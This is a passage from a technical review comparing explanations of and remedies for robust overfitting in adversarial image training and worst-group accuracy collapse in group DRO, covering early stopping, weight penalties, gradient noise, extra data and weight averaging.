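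To check whether the same images are hard across training runs, Dong and colleagues trained two networks from different random seeds and ranked all the training images by their loss under attack. The two rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, so, ignoring ties, about 92% of image pairs were in the same order in both. Robust overfitting disappeared when the attacks were small. A penalty on overconfident predictions cut the fall in robust accuracy from 7.7 points to 1.0.

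These results are compatible with the hard-example account, but none of them isolates the effect of the hard examples. The consistent ranking shows that some images are hard but doesn't show that fitting them does damage, and the penalty applies to every training image, not just the hard ones.

### Removing examples by their loss

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with attacks of 8/255 and discarded images whose loss under attack fell within chosen ranges. Discarding small-loss images from the start of training eliminated robust overfitting, but discarding large-loss images at about epoch 100, just before it normally begins, did not. They found the same pattern with other datasets, networks and types of attack.

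This seems to contradict the hard-example account, and Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, credit Hameed and Buesser with pointing out the conflict. But an image's loss changes during training. Yu and colleagues separated the images whose loss was already small before the learning-rate drop from those whose loss became small only afterward, and the second set caused most of the overfitting. If an image has a large loss at epoch 90 and a small one at epoch 120, the network fitted it late, and Dong and colleagues would probably call it a memorized hard example.

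The small-loss category is also broad enough to include misclassified images. In the remedy that Yu and colleagues built on this finding, the CIFAR-10 threshold is a cross-entropy loss of 1.5, which corresponds to a 22% probability for the correct class. An image of a cat would therefore count as small-loss even if the network gave it 25% for "cat" and 50% for "dog".

The results on large-loss images are harder to reconcile with the idea that fitting the hardest images caused the decline, because discarding them at epoch 100 did not reduce it. The network may have gone on to fit the next hardest images instead. Dong and colleagues did see a smaller decline when they adapted Co-teaching, a method in which two networks select training examples for each other and leave out those that seem to have noisy labels. Robust accuracy fell by only 0.75 points, from 51.3% to 50.5%, although its peak was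 lower than the 52.6% of ordinary PGD training. Co-teaching keeps filtering as the networks change, which may explain why it was more effective than a single removal.

Both accounts are therefore compatible with the damage coming from images the network fits late, but they differ on whether those images are the hardest or of middling difficulty. One could test this by ranking the images before the learning-rate drop, as Dong and colleagues did, and checking where the images that later become small-loss fall in the ranking.

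Yu and colleagues instead attribute the damage to robustness to training on weak attacks. They argue that an attack of fixed size becomes too weak for some images as the network becomes more robust. To test this, they raised the loss on small-loss images in two ways. The first multiplied each small loss up to 1.5, which also enlarged its gradient. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the fall in robust accuracy shrank from 7.9 points to almost nothing, and the best accuracy rose from 52.3% to 56.9%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, the best accuracy was only 28.1%, compared with 48.0% for ordinary adversarial training. PGD had greatly overstated the network's robustness, so this version provides little evidence about the cause of robust overfitting.

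The second version raised the same losses by perturbing the network's weights. It reached 50.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and ended at 50.3%, which is better support for the small-loss account. But weight perturbation also favors weights that tolerate small changes, so its success might not depend on which images it targets.

### The learning rate and the strength of the attack

Earlier experiments by Rice and colleagues compared ways of lowering the learning rate. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs at a constant rate of 0.1, and robust test accuracy did not decline. In other runs they lowered the rate at various times, and robust test accuracy then declined every time. Together with the SVHN runs described earlier, this suggests that a low rate matters more than the act of lowering it.

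Wang and colleagues describe adversarial training as a game between a learner, which updates the weights, and an attacker, which perturbs the images. At a high learning rate, the two reach a balance in which the attacker still succeeds on many training images. Lowering the rate breaks this balance by letting the learner draw more intricate boundaries around individual images.

They explain the resulting harm using non-robust features, which Ilyas and colleagues defined in earlier work as patterns that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Suppose an attack adds a faint cat pattern to a photograph of a dog. At a high learning rate, the network keeps classifying the image as a cat. At a low learning rate, it can memorize the image by associating the cat pattern with the label "dog". This false association makes it easier to disguise a new photograph of a cat, because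 an attacker can add more of the cat pattern and the network will classify the photograph as a dog.

Several of their experiments test parts of this story:

- They collected attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and showed the same images to later versions of the network. At a constant learning rate, later versions classified fewer than 25% correctly. After the rate dropped, they got most of them right, but this improvement did not carry over to test images.
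- To check that the perturbations contain class patterns, they gave misclassified images the wrong labels that the network had chosen and continued with ordinary training. The network reached over 55% accuracy on clean test images with their true labels. With random labels, accuracy fell to about 10%.
- They strengthened the non-robust features in the training images by up to 4/255 and trained for ten more epochs. Stronger features did more damage to robust test accuracy, and the damage was much greater with a learning-rate drop than without one. For comparison, they also trained on images with random noise of the same size.

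The most specific prediction is about pairs of classes. For example, if the network memorizes dogs with cat patterns, then frequent dog-to-cat errors in training before the learning rate drops should predict a rise in cat-to-dog errors on test images afterward. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between the two increased after the drop but stayed close to zero when the learning rate was constant. Errors between pairs of classes also became more symmetric. A network that became less biased toward certain classes would also show some of this symmetry, so the result supports the false-rule account but doesn't prove it.

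Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the learning-rate drop and the strength of the attack. Larger drops, up to a factor of 20, caused steadily worse robust overfitting. Larger attacks made it worse only up to about 10/255, then made it milder. Dong and colleagues and Yu and colleagues had both observed that small attacks don't cause robust overfitting, but if label noise were the only cause, it should keep getting worse as attacks grow. Wang and colleagues explain that a strong enough attack stops the network from memorizing at all, much as PGD training failed to fit random labels. A network trained against very large attacks may also have less robust accuracy to lose.

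### Retraining on saved attacks

Adversarial training changes the training data as it proceeds, because the attacks depend on the current weights. Tian and Mao asked whether the data becomes harder to learn from. They saved checkpoints during PGD training and used each one to attack every training and test image. They then trained a network from random weights on each perturbed training set, with no further attacks, and measured its error on the test set perturbed by the same checkpoint.

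| Dataset | Test error, earlier checkpoint (%) | Test error, later checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 (epoch 80) | 23.9 (epoch 120) |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.0 (epoch 80) | 49.0 (epoch 120) |
| Ten-class subset of ImageNet | 21.7 (epoch 20) | 38.5 (epoch 60) |

The rise in the new networks' error coincided with robust overfitting on all three datasets. On MNIST, where robust overfitting did not occur, their error stayed low throughout. On CIFAR-10, a stronger penalty on weight size reduced both the robust generalization gap and the new networks' error, and a weaker penalty increased both. The new networks share no weights with the original one, so the rising error must come from the perturbed images.

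Tian and Mao link this to what they call local dispersion. Take an image $x$, add two independent random perturbations $\rho$ and $\rho'$, and run the attack from each starting point. If $Q_t$ is the attack against the network at time $t$, the dispersion is the expected squared distance between the two results:

$$\gamma_t(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\,\|Q_t(x + \rho) - Q_t(x + \rho')\|_2^2.$$

When dispersion is low, the attack moves similar images to similar places, so a perturbed training image is a good guide to a perturbed test image. Tian and Mao prove an upper bound on the generalization gap that grows with the square root of the average dispersion. In their measurements, dispersion rose during training even though the perturbations became smaller. The directions of the perturbations became more varied, perhaps because the network's decision boundary had become more irregular.

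The bound explains only part of the increase. Each colour value can vary by at most $\epsilon$ in either direction, so the dispersion term is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times a second term that doesn't depend on dispersion. For a fixed loss function, even the largest possible change in dispersion would therefore raise the bound by a factor of less than 2.5, whereas the measured error on CIFAR-10 rose more than sixfold.

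The starting error of 3.6% was slightly below the roughly 4% that Tian and Mao give for ordinary training on clean CIFAR-10, which suggests that the perturbations may help a network classify the images. The attack uses the correct label to perturb each image, including test images, so the perturbation can reveal that label. Wang and colleagues' relabelling experiment also found class information in perturbations. A new network may learn to use this clue from early attacks, and the clue may become harder to use once the attacks are more dispersed. In that case, the rising error would partly measure the loss of the clue, and the perturbed images need not be causing robust overfitting.

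### Rare groups and the last layer

In group-robust training, the gap between training and test accuracy is consistent with memorization of rare examples. Sagawa and colleagues' long group DRO runs ended with near-perfect training accuracy in every group, so the worst group's test accuracy was at least 22 points below its training accuracy on Waterbirds, 33 points on MultiNLI and 58 points on CelebA. The gap in average accuracy was at most 3, 18 and 5 points, respectively.

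A group average can't show whether the network memorized particular images, though. To measure that, one could train many networks, some with a given photograph of a blond man and some without it, and compare how often each set classifies it correctly. A large difference would mean that classifying the photograph correctly depends on having trained on it. The balancing experiments described earlier test this only indirectly.

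Memorization could damage a network by erasing useful features or by changing how the network uses them. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) separated these possibilities with deep feature reweighting. The method freezes all of a trained network except its last layer, which turns the features into class scores. It then trains a new last layer by logistic regression on held-out data with equal numbers from each group. If the frozen features no longer contained information about the bird, a new last layer couldn't recover it.

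On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%. Group DRO with early stopping already had 90.6%, and retraining left it at about 90%. After retraining, no group-robust method beat ERM by more than one or two points on any of the six datasets. Group DRO's advantage came mostly from better last-layer weights, not better features.

Most of the final group DRO checkpoints had poor worst-group accuracy. Retraining the last layer improved these checkpoints significantly but did not improve the best checkpoints. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that, late in training, the network may give more weight to spurious features while still preserving information about the core ones.

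This is consistent with the linear memorization model in the previous section, in which the classifier relies on the spurious feature and memorizes the exceptions. Details memorized from the training images don't help a last layer trained on held-out images, so it has to use features that generalize. But the held-out data is also more balanced than the training set, which might alone explain the improvement.

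Hill and colleagues tested that possibility by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for the retraining. They kept the amount of data at each stage constant. Retraining generally improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data. They did not find the neural collapse they had first suspected, in which all the training examples of a class end up with nearly identical features. The variation within classes did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

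Even so, a network's features can remain useful after a collapse like the one caused by upweighting the smaller class on CelebA. Retraining the last layer of the CelebA network on class-balanced held-out data, which did not require group labels, brought its worst-group accuracy within one standard deviation of the best ERM result with any balancing method.

It is uncertain how far this applies beyond pretrained networks. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and not trained on Waterbirds, and fitted only a new last layer. It reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy, compared with 92.9% when they also fine-tuned the rest of the network on Waterbirds. The network therefore had good features before training on Waterbirds began, which late training could preserve. Training on the target data mattered more on CelebA and the other image datasets, where it improved the features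 of every network they tried.

### Fixed examples and moving attacks

Last-layer retraining would also be a useful test of robust overfitting. One could take the final network and the best checkpoint from an adversarial training run, freeze all but the last layer of each, and retrain that layer on attacked held-out images. If the two networks then had similar robust accuracy, robust overfitting would, like worst-group collapse, be largely a failure of the last layer.

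A full recovery seems less likely under attack, because perturbing an image also changes its features. Suppose a network's only useful feature has a value of +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 1.5. The attack can move cats to −0.5 and dogs to +0.5, so no linear last layer can resist it. The group adversary doesn't change the image or its features, so a last layer can use any features that distinguish landbirds from waterbirds on both backgrounds.

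Late fitting of hard examples is the explanation most likely to apply to both methods. Group DRO can memorize an unusual or mislabelled image without any attack, and Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds is known to contain incorrect labels. In adversarial training, however, the attack can make even a clear image hard to fit. The small-loss finding may also transfer only in part. Researchers could check whether worst-group accuracy falls as the losses on rare examples become small, but group DRO has no perturbation that could become too weak for those examples.

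The learner–attacker account applies less well to group-robust training. A low learning rate could help a network memorize details in either setting. But once a network fits every training example, the group adversary has no large loss to find, whereas a perturbation attack may still find a large loss near each image. Wang and colleagues reduced robust overfitting by allowing larger perturbations after the learning-rate drop, an option the group adversary lacks. Their explanation of the damage also requires an attacker that adds misleading patterns to images.

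A group version of Tian and Mao's experiment could train a new network at each checkpoint on data sampled according to the group weights at that checkpoint. The images would stay the same, but the problem could still become harder as the weight moved to fewer of them. With equal weight on each Waterbirds group, the 4,795 training images have an effective sample size of about 650, using the standard formula $1/\sum_i w_i^2$ for example weights $w_i$ that sum to one. With all the weight on waterbirds on land, the effective sample size falls to 56, the number of images in that group.

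## Early stopping, weight penalties, gradient noise and more data as remedies

Adversarial training and group-robust training can both lose worst-case accuracy when training runs long, so the simplest remedy is to stop sooner. Researchers have also tried penalizing large weights, adding noise to the gradients and training on more data. Most of these studies cover either adversarial attacks or group robustness, but Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested gradient noise on both in *What You See is What You Get*.

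### Early stopping

Rice and colleagues chose checkpoints by test accuracy in their main runs, which a practitioner can't do. To see whether held-out data would work as well, they set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They attacked these images throughout the training of a ResNet-18 and kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. Its robust error on the test set was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

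Early stopping also changes how adversarial training methods compare. The published robust error of 43.4% for TRADES on CIFAR-10, which many researchers regarded as a substantial improvement on PGD training, came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues also took the best checkpoint from PGD training, its robust error was 42.3% with the same network design and 20-step attack.

Sagawa and colleagues used the crudest form of early stopping for group DRO, fixing the training length in advance at one to three epochs. The table compares worst-group accuracy on training and test data for those runs.

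| Dataset | ERM, training (%) | ERM, test (%) | Group DRO, training (%) | Group DRO, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

On Waterbirds, ERM had almost no gap between training and test after one epoch, but it was wrong on more than 90% of its worst group in both. Stopping early keeps the gap small. It can't lower the worst-case training loss, which is the job of the group DRO objective. On MultiNLI the objective seems to have helped with the gap as well, since group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 5.6 points lower on test data than in training, compared with 12.6 points for ERM. (The test scores above the training scores on the image datasets probably arise because the training figures average over an epoch in which the network was still improving.)

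One epoch may be too short for ERM. In a larger comparison, Sagawa and colleagues chose the epoch and the strength of a weight penalty by worst-group accuracy on validation data. ERM then reached 63.7% on Waterbirds, 47.8% on CelebA and 66.4% on MultiNLI, only 0.7 to 6.7 points above its scores after long training. Group DRO reached 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%. Group-balanced upsampling reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, but its 64.8% on MultiNLI was below ERM.

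### What the held-out data must contain

Early stopping for adversarial training requires extra computation but no extra annotation. Attacking 1,000 held-out images once per epoch adds about 2% to the computation needed to attack the other 49,000. The attack has to be strong enough to expose false robustness, as the weak PGD scores in Yu and colleagues' loss-scaling experiment showed.

Early stopping for group DRO requires a group label for every held-out example, and enough examples of the rarest group to measure its accuracy. CelebA's validation set contains 182 blond men, so an accuracy of 88% on that group has a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the Waterbirds validation set of about 1,200 images had the same proportions as the training set, it would include about 14 waterbirds on land, and each mistake would lower the group's accuracy by about 7 points. Sagawa and colleagues avoided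 this by placing each type of bird equally often on land and water in the validation set. They warn that tuning on a skewed validation set would probably be noisier.

Group labels are expensive (Han and Zou, 2024, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*), but methods that infer the groups usually have lower worst-group accuracy than methods that use the true labels. Approximate groups can still preserve most of the benefit. Sagawa and colleagues repeated a CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% using the true groups and 37.8% for ERM.

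The right time to stop can also come early and be hard to identify. Kulynych and colleagues trained models with group-balanced upsampling on CelebA and two other image datasets and tracked worst-group accuracy. The gap between training and test accuracy sometimes began to widen very early, and test accuracy fluctuated a lot from epoch to epoch.

### A failure that stopping does not cure

With very little data, adversarial training can have higher robust error than ordinary training even at its best epoch. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 20 bird photographs. Their attack brightened or darkened only the bird, changing colour values by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stopping each run at its lowest robust error on held-out data narrowed the difference between the two methods, but adversarial training still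 had an average robust error of 33.5%, compared with 29.1% for ordinary training.

The photographs came from a new version of Waterbirds with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds and randomly chosen backgrounds. The background didn't predict the label, so the experiment doesn't test group robustness.

Clarysse and colleagues explain the result with a linear model in which the first feature is $r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other, and all the remaining features are noise. The attack changes only the first feature, by up to $c$, so it acts directly on the information that identifies the class. Adversarial training without a penalty converges to a classifier whose parameters are proportional to

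$$\big(r - 2c,\ 2\tilde\gamma\,\tilde\theta\big),$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is a direction of length one among the noise features and $\tilde\gamma$ is the margin that the noise features alone can give. As $c$ grows, the classifier puts less weight on the only useful feature.

In one of their simulations, $r$ is 12, and there are 50 examples with 1,000 features each. The noise has variance one, which makes $\tilde\gamma$ about 4.5. Ordinary training gives the useful feature about 1.3 times as much weight as all the noise features together. Training against attacks of size 4 reduces this ratio to about 0.45. If the test attack also has size 4, the formula gives a robust error of about 0.4% for ordinary training and 19% for adversarial training.

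On the photographs, too, adversarial training slightly reduced the share of predictions that the attack could change but caused many more mistakes on unaltered images. With more than about 200 training photographs, adversarial training had lower robust error than ordinary training. The problem in the small datasets was therefore mostly that the attacks removed information the network needed, which choosing an earlier checkpoint can't restore.

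### Weight penalties

Sagawa and colleagues raised the strength $\lambda$ of the $\ell_2$ penalty from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. This kept both ERM and group DRO from fitting all the training data.

Group DRO then reached a worst-group test accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, within two points of the short runs. ERM fell to 21.3% and 37.8%, below its scores with the usual penalty. The ERM networks could no longer fit every training image, and they misclassified about 60% of those in the worst group. These results agree with Zhai and colleagues' theorem that a penalty matters only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data.

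On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven weight penalties between 0.01 and 10. Worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than that of the standard BERT model, which has no penalty. Early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points on the same dataset, so the two remedies aren't interchangeable even within group DRO.

Weight penalties did little for adversarial training. With the best $\ell_2$ penalty that Rice and colleagues found, robust error on CIFAR-10 was 46.4% at the best checkpoint but 55.2% at the end of training. (Their preprint lists the difference as 55.2, evidently a misprint for 8.8 points, and gives the penalty strength as 0.05 in the text but 0.005 in a figure caption.) An $\ell_1$ penalty, which favours weights of exactly zero, ended slightly better, at 53.0%, but its best checkpoint was worse, at 48.6%.

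Rice and colleagues found that a penalty strong enough to eliminate robust overfitting also constrained the network too much. In the gap equation, such a penalty shrinks the gap but raises the worst-case training loss by at least as much. Tian and Mao's experiments fit this account, since stronger penalties reduced the robust generalization gap on CIFAR-10. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO with the strong penalty still classified 97.5% of its worst training group correctly. This may be because the Waterbirds networks started from pretrained features that already separated the birds well, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks had to learn robust features from the start.

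### Group adjustments

A penalty treats all groups alike, but some groups generalize much worse than others. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test data than in training. For the largest group, the difference was 1.0 point. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of each group's gap to its training loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \Big\{ \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big\}.$$

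The constant $C$ sets the size of the adjustment, and the square root matches how standard generalization bounds depend on sample size. On Waterbirds the best value was $C = 2$, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss of the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. The largest group's training loss can therefore be up to 0.23 higher than the smallest group's without determining the maximum. At $C = 4$ the adjustment was too strong, which helped the smaller groups but hurt the larger ones.

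The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8% and barely changed the average. The square-root rule is only a rough guide. The largest Waterbirds group is about 62 times the size of the smallest, so the rule predicts a gap about 8 times as large for the smallest group, not 15 times.

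Group adjustments don't prevent memorization. They put more weight on fitting the smallest group, which is the easiest to memorize, so they depend on a weight penalty or early stopping to keep the generalization gap small. They also have no direct counterpart in adversarial training, because that objective is a sum over examples, and adding a constant to each term, as the adjustments do to each group's loss, doesn't change which weights minimize it.

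### One definition of the gap for attacks and groups

Kulynych and colleagues looked for a property of training that would close both kinds of gap at once. Let $T(S)$ be the network that a training algorithm produces from a set $S$ of $n$ examples. Let $\phi(z, \theta)$ be any function that scores a network with weights $\theta$ on an example $z$, with scores from 0 to 1. The algorithm satisfies distributional generalization at level $s$ if, for every such function,

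$$\Big|\, \mathbb{E}_{S,\; z \sim S}\ \phi(z, T(S)) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{S,\; z \sim \mathcal{D}}\ \phi(z, T(S)) \,\Big| \le s.$$

In the first term $z$ is a random training example, and in the second it is a new example from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Both terms average over training sets and the randomness of training. Ordinary generalization requires this condition only when $\phi$ is the loss. Here $\phi$ can also be an indicator that equals 1 when a PGD attack on $z$ succeeds, or one that equals 1 when $z$ is a waterbird on land that the network misclassifies, so the definition applies to both attacks and groups.

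The property follows from a strong form of stability. An algorithm is stable at level $s$ in total variation if replacing one training example changes the probability of any outcome of training by at most $s$. The proof compares two experiments:

- Draw $n - 1$ examples and two more, $z$ and $z'$. Train on the $n - 1$ examples together with $z$, then score the network on $z$. This is a training score.
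- Train on the $n - 1$ examples together with $z'$, then score the network on $z$. This is a test score, because $z$ took no part in training.

The experiments differ by one training example. By stability, the average scores can differ by at most $s$.

The definition alone guarantees little for a rare group. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA, so an overall difference of 0.01 could in principle come entirely from them, with their own error rate differing by 100 percentage points. Kulynych and colleagues strengthen the guarantee by repeating the proof with both $z$ and $z'$ drawn from the same group. Stability at level 0.01 then limits the difference in error rate for blond men to one percentage point on average.

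Differential privacy provides this stability. It is a standard for protecting people whose data an algorithm uses, and in its simplest form it requires that changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\beta$, where $\beta$ is the privacy budget (usually written $\varepsilon$). Kulynych and colleagues prove that such an algorithm is stable at level

$$s = \frac{e^\beta - 1}{e^\beta + 1},$$

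and that no smaller value holds for every private algorithm. A budget of 0.1 gives 0.05 and a budget of 1 gives 0.46. Many of their CelebA experiments used budgets from 2 to 12, for which the theorem allows a gap of 76 points or more. The much smaller gaps they measured are therefore evidence from experiments and not a consequence of the theorem.

### Private training on CelebA

At each gradient step, the standard private training algorithm clips every example's gradient to a maximum length, which limits how far one example can move the weights. It then adds Gaussian noise that hides much of the remaining influence. Kulynych and colleagues combined this with group-balanced upsampling, which they call importance sampling.

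The networks trained on CelebA for the full 50 epochs without early stopping or other regularization. These runs directly test whether the remedy prevents worst-group collapse. The table gives accuracy on blond men.

| Training method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99 | 42 |
| Importance weighting | 99 | 49 |
| Importance sampling | 100 | 38 |
| Private training | 41 | 29 |
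| Private training with importance sampling | 96 | 85 |

Private training without importance sampling had a fairly small gap between training and test accuracy, but both were low. Like early-stopped ERM, it limited the gap without pushing the network enough to fit the rare group. With importance sampling it reached 85%, not far below early-stopped group DRO, but test accuracy on people who weren't blond fell to about 92%, from at least 96% with importance sampling alone.

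Importance sampling also weakens the privacy guarantee, which depends on the highest probability of drawing any one example. That probability has to be large when a group is tiny. Kulynych and colleagues think this is why overall accuracy fell sharply on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs whose smallest group has 309 of 550,000 training images.

### Gradient noise without clipping

Private training tends to lower accuracy, so Kulynych and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the noise but drops the clipping. Without clipping, a single example can contribute an arbitrarily large gradient, which a fixed amount of noise may not hide. The guarantees of privacy and distributional generalization no longer hold, so the method needs support from experiments.

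They added noise to importance sampling, importance weighting and group DRO, and compared each noisy version with the same method under an $\ell_2$ penalty. Each cell lists worst-group accuracy with the penalty, then with noise. UTKFace is a dataset of face photographs.

| Dataset | Importance sampling (%) | Importance weighting (%) | Group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 82.4, 84.9 | 89.0, 88.5 | 84.5, 83.3 |
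| UTKFace | 85.8, 85.5 | 86.5, 88.5 | 85.2, 87.5 |
| iNaturalist | 70.6, 71.0 | 67.6, 70.9 | 67.3, 56.4 |
| CivilComments | 64.3, 71.9 | 65.7, 69.9 | 67.3, 71.3 |
| MultiNLI | 70.4, 70.8 | 68.1, 69.7 | 75.9, 78.0 |

Noise did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, most clearly on CivilComments. But group DRO lost almost 11 points on iNaturalist, and several differences are too small to interpret. Kulynych and colleagues caution against ranking the methods, because validation and test accuracy differed by up to 5 points in their experiments and only CelebA had repeated runs on different splits.

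They also chose the best epoch on validation data for every method in the table, so the scores compare noise with a penalty when both use early stopping. We can't tell from these scores whether noise alone would prevent worst-group collapse in a long run.

In the adversarial training experiment, Kulynych and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without early stopping, using attacks of up to 8/255, and varied the standard deviation of the gradient noise from 0 to 0.01. Without noise, robust accuracy was about 30 points lower on test images than on training images. Adding noise reduced this gap to less than 10 points. At a standard deviation of 0.0005, robust test accuracy was higher than without noise and comparable to that with early stopping. More noise kept the gap small but lowered robust accuracy.

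The gap between training and test accuracy narrowed in different ways in the two settings. On CelebA, adding clipping and noise to importance sampling lowered worst-group accuracy by 4 points on the training set and raised it by 47 points on the test set. On CIFAR-10, noise at its best setting did about as well as early stopping, which typically recovers around 8 points of robust test accuracy for a ResNet-18. More than half of the 20-point reduction in the robust gap must therefore have come from lower accuracy on attacked training images.

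Stability is too general a remedy to show that the two problems have the same cause, even if it works on both. The theorem covers every scoring function, so a sufficiently stable algorithm would close a gap that came from mislabelled images, spurious backgrounds or dispersed attacks. Even an algorithm that ignored its training data would have no gap, because it would be perfectly stable.

The theorem implies that an algorithm with a large gap must be unstable, and both failures involve large gaps. However, total variation is a very strict measure of instability. If ordinary training uses a fixed random seed, replacing one image almost always changes the final weights at least slightly, and any such change counts as maximal instability, even when the network generalizes well. Nearly all ordinary training is therefore unstable in this sense, so this instability can't distinguish the runs in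 which worst-case accuracy collapses.

### More training data

Adding data was the only remedy in Rice and colleagues' tests that clearly improved on early stopping for adversarial training. They used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 unlabelled images, ten times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set contains. The best checkpoint of a ResNet-18 trained on the enlarged set had a robust error of 40.2%, compared with 46.7% without the extra images.

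By the end of training, the average robust error was back up to 47.1%, but Rice and colleagues attribute this mainly to instability rather than robust overfitting. Robust error fluctuated from epoch to epoch even after training had converged, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points over the last five epochs. Early stopping still helped because it could select one of the better epochs.

Altering the existing images was less effective than adding new ones. Training with Cutout, which masks a random square of each image, gave a robust error of 46.7% at the best checkpoint and 48.8% at the end. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, gave 46.3% and 49.1%. Robust error rose much less after the best checkpoint with either method than with the $\ell_2$ penalty, but neither improved much on the best checkpoint of plain adversarial training.

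The same method would be risky for group-robust training. An ordinary classifier makes most of its mistakes on the rare groups, so it would mislabel many of the images that this training needs most. Sagawa and colleagues' fully trained ERM network misclassified 40% of waterbirds on land. If such a network labelled new bird photographs, a large share of the waterbirds on land would enter the training set as landbirds.

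The choice of which examples to add also matters more in group-robust training than in adversarial training. If a group's generalization gap shrinks with the square root of its size, as assumed in the group adjustment, halving the gap for waterbirds on land would take 224 of them instead of 56. This would require 168 more photographs if one could collect only waterbirds on land, but more than 14,000 if one collected photographs in the original proportions.

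Group proportions also matter in the linear memorization model of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues. In the earlier example with 950 majority and 50 minority examples, doubling both groups does not remove the preference for the spurious feature, but adding about 100 examples to the minority alone is enough to reverse it.

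## Weight averaging as a remedy

Weight averaging combines the weights from many training steps into a single network of the same size and speed, whereas early stopping keeps only one checkpoint. In adversarial training, averaging raises robust accuracy and slows its decline, but doesn't reliably prevent it. In group-robust training, the closest experiments mostly test sharpness-aware training, a related method that also favours solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss.

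### Equal and exponential averages

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, introduced stochastic weight averaging (SWA). Training runs normally for about three quarters of its usual length, then continues at a constant or cyclical learning rate. At the end of each epoch or cycle, the procedure adds the current weights $w$ to an average of the $n$ sets it has already collected:

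$$w_{\text{SWA}} \leftarrow \frac{n\, w_{\text{SWA}} + w}{n + 1}.$$

Every collected network counts equally in the average. For a Wide ResNet that normally trains for 200 epochs, the last 50 epochs supply about 50 networks, each contributing about 2%. Averaging does not affect the training run. After averaging, one more pass over the data recomputes the statistics that batch normalization layers use to rescale their inputs, because no earlier pass used the averaged weights.

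The exponential moving average (EMA) introduced earlier, $\bar{w} \leftarrow \tau \bar{w} + (1-\tau) w$, gives older weights progressively less influence. The weights from $k$ steps ago contribute a share $(1-\tau)\tau^k$, so the latest $n$ steps contribute $1 - \tau^n$. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses $\tau = 0.999$ on CIFAR-10 with batches of 512 images, which makes an epoch just under 100 steps. The latest 1,000 steps, or about ten epochs, therefore supply 63% of the average, and the latest 3,000 steps supply 95%. With batches of 128, an epoch has four times as many steps and 1,000 steps cover only about two and a half epochs, so decay rates from different experiments are hard to compare without the batch size.

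### Noise and drift

Each training step estimates the gradient from a small batch, so the weights keep jumping around a good solution without settling. Averaging the weights over many steps cancels much of this noise. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, without adversarial examples, at a fixed learning rate of 0.05 for 300 epochs. Individual checkpoints stayed at about 65% test accuracy, but averaging their weights from epoch 140 onward gave 81.7%.

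Averaging may also help because of the shape of the loss. The weights with low training loss form a region, and training tends to end near its edge, where the loss climbs steeply on one side. The region of low test loss is similar but slightly shifted. Suppose a network has a single weight, with low training loss between −1 and 1 and low test loss between −0.5 and 1.5. A network at −1 fits the training data but does badly on new data. Averaging it with a network at 1 gives a weight of 0, which is inside both regions.

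Real networks showed the same pattern. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues had to move much further in random directions from the averaged weights than from ordinary weights to raise the error by the same amount. The averaged networks often had slightly higher training loss and clearly better test accuracy. In the gap equation, averaging increased the training term a little and reduced the gap by more.

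An averaged network also behaves much like an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the $i$-th set of weights and their average $\bar{w}$, then

$$f(w_i) = f(\bar{w}) + \langle \nabla f(\bar{w}), \Delta_i \rangle + O(\|\Delta_i\|^2).$$

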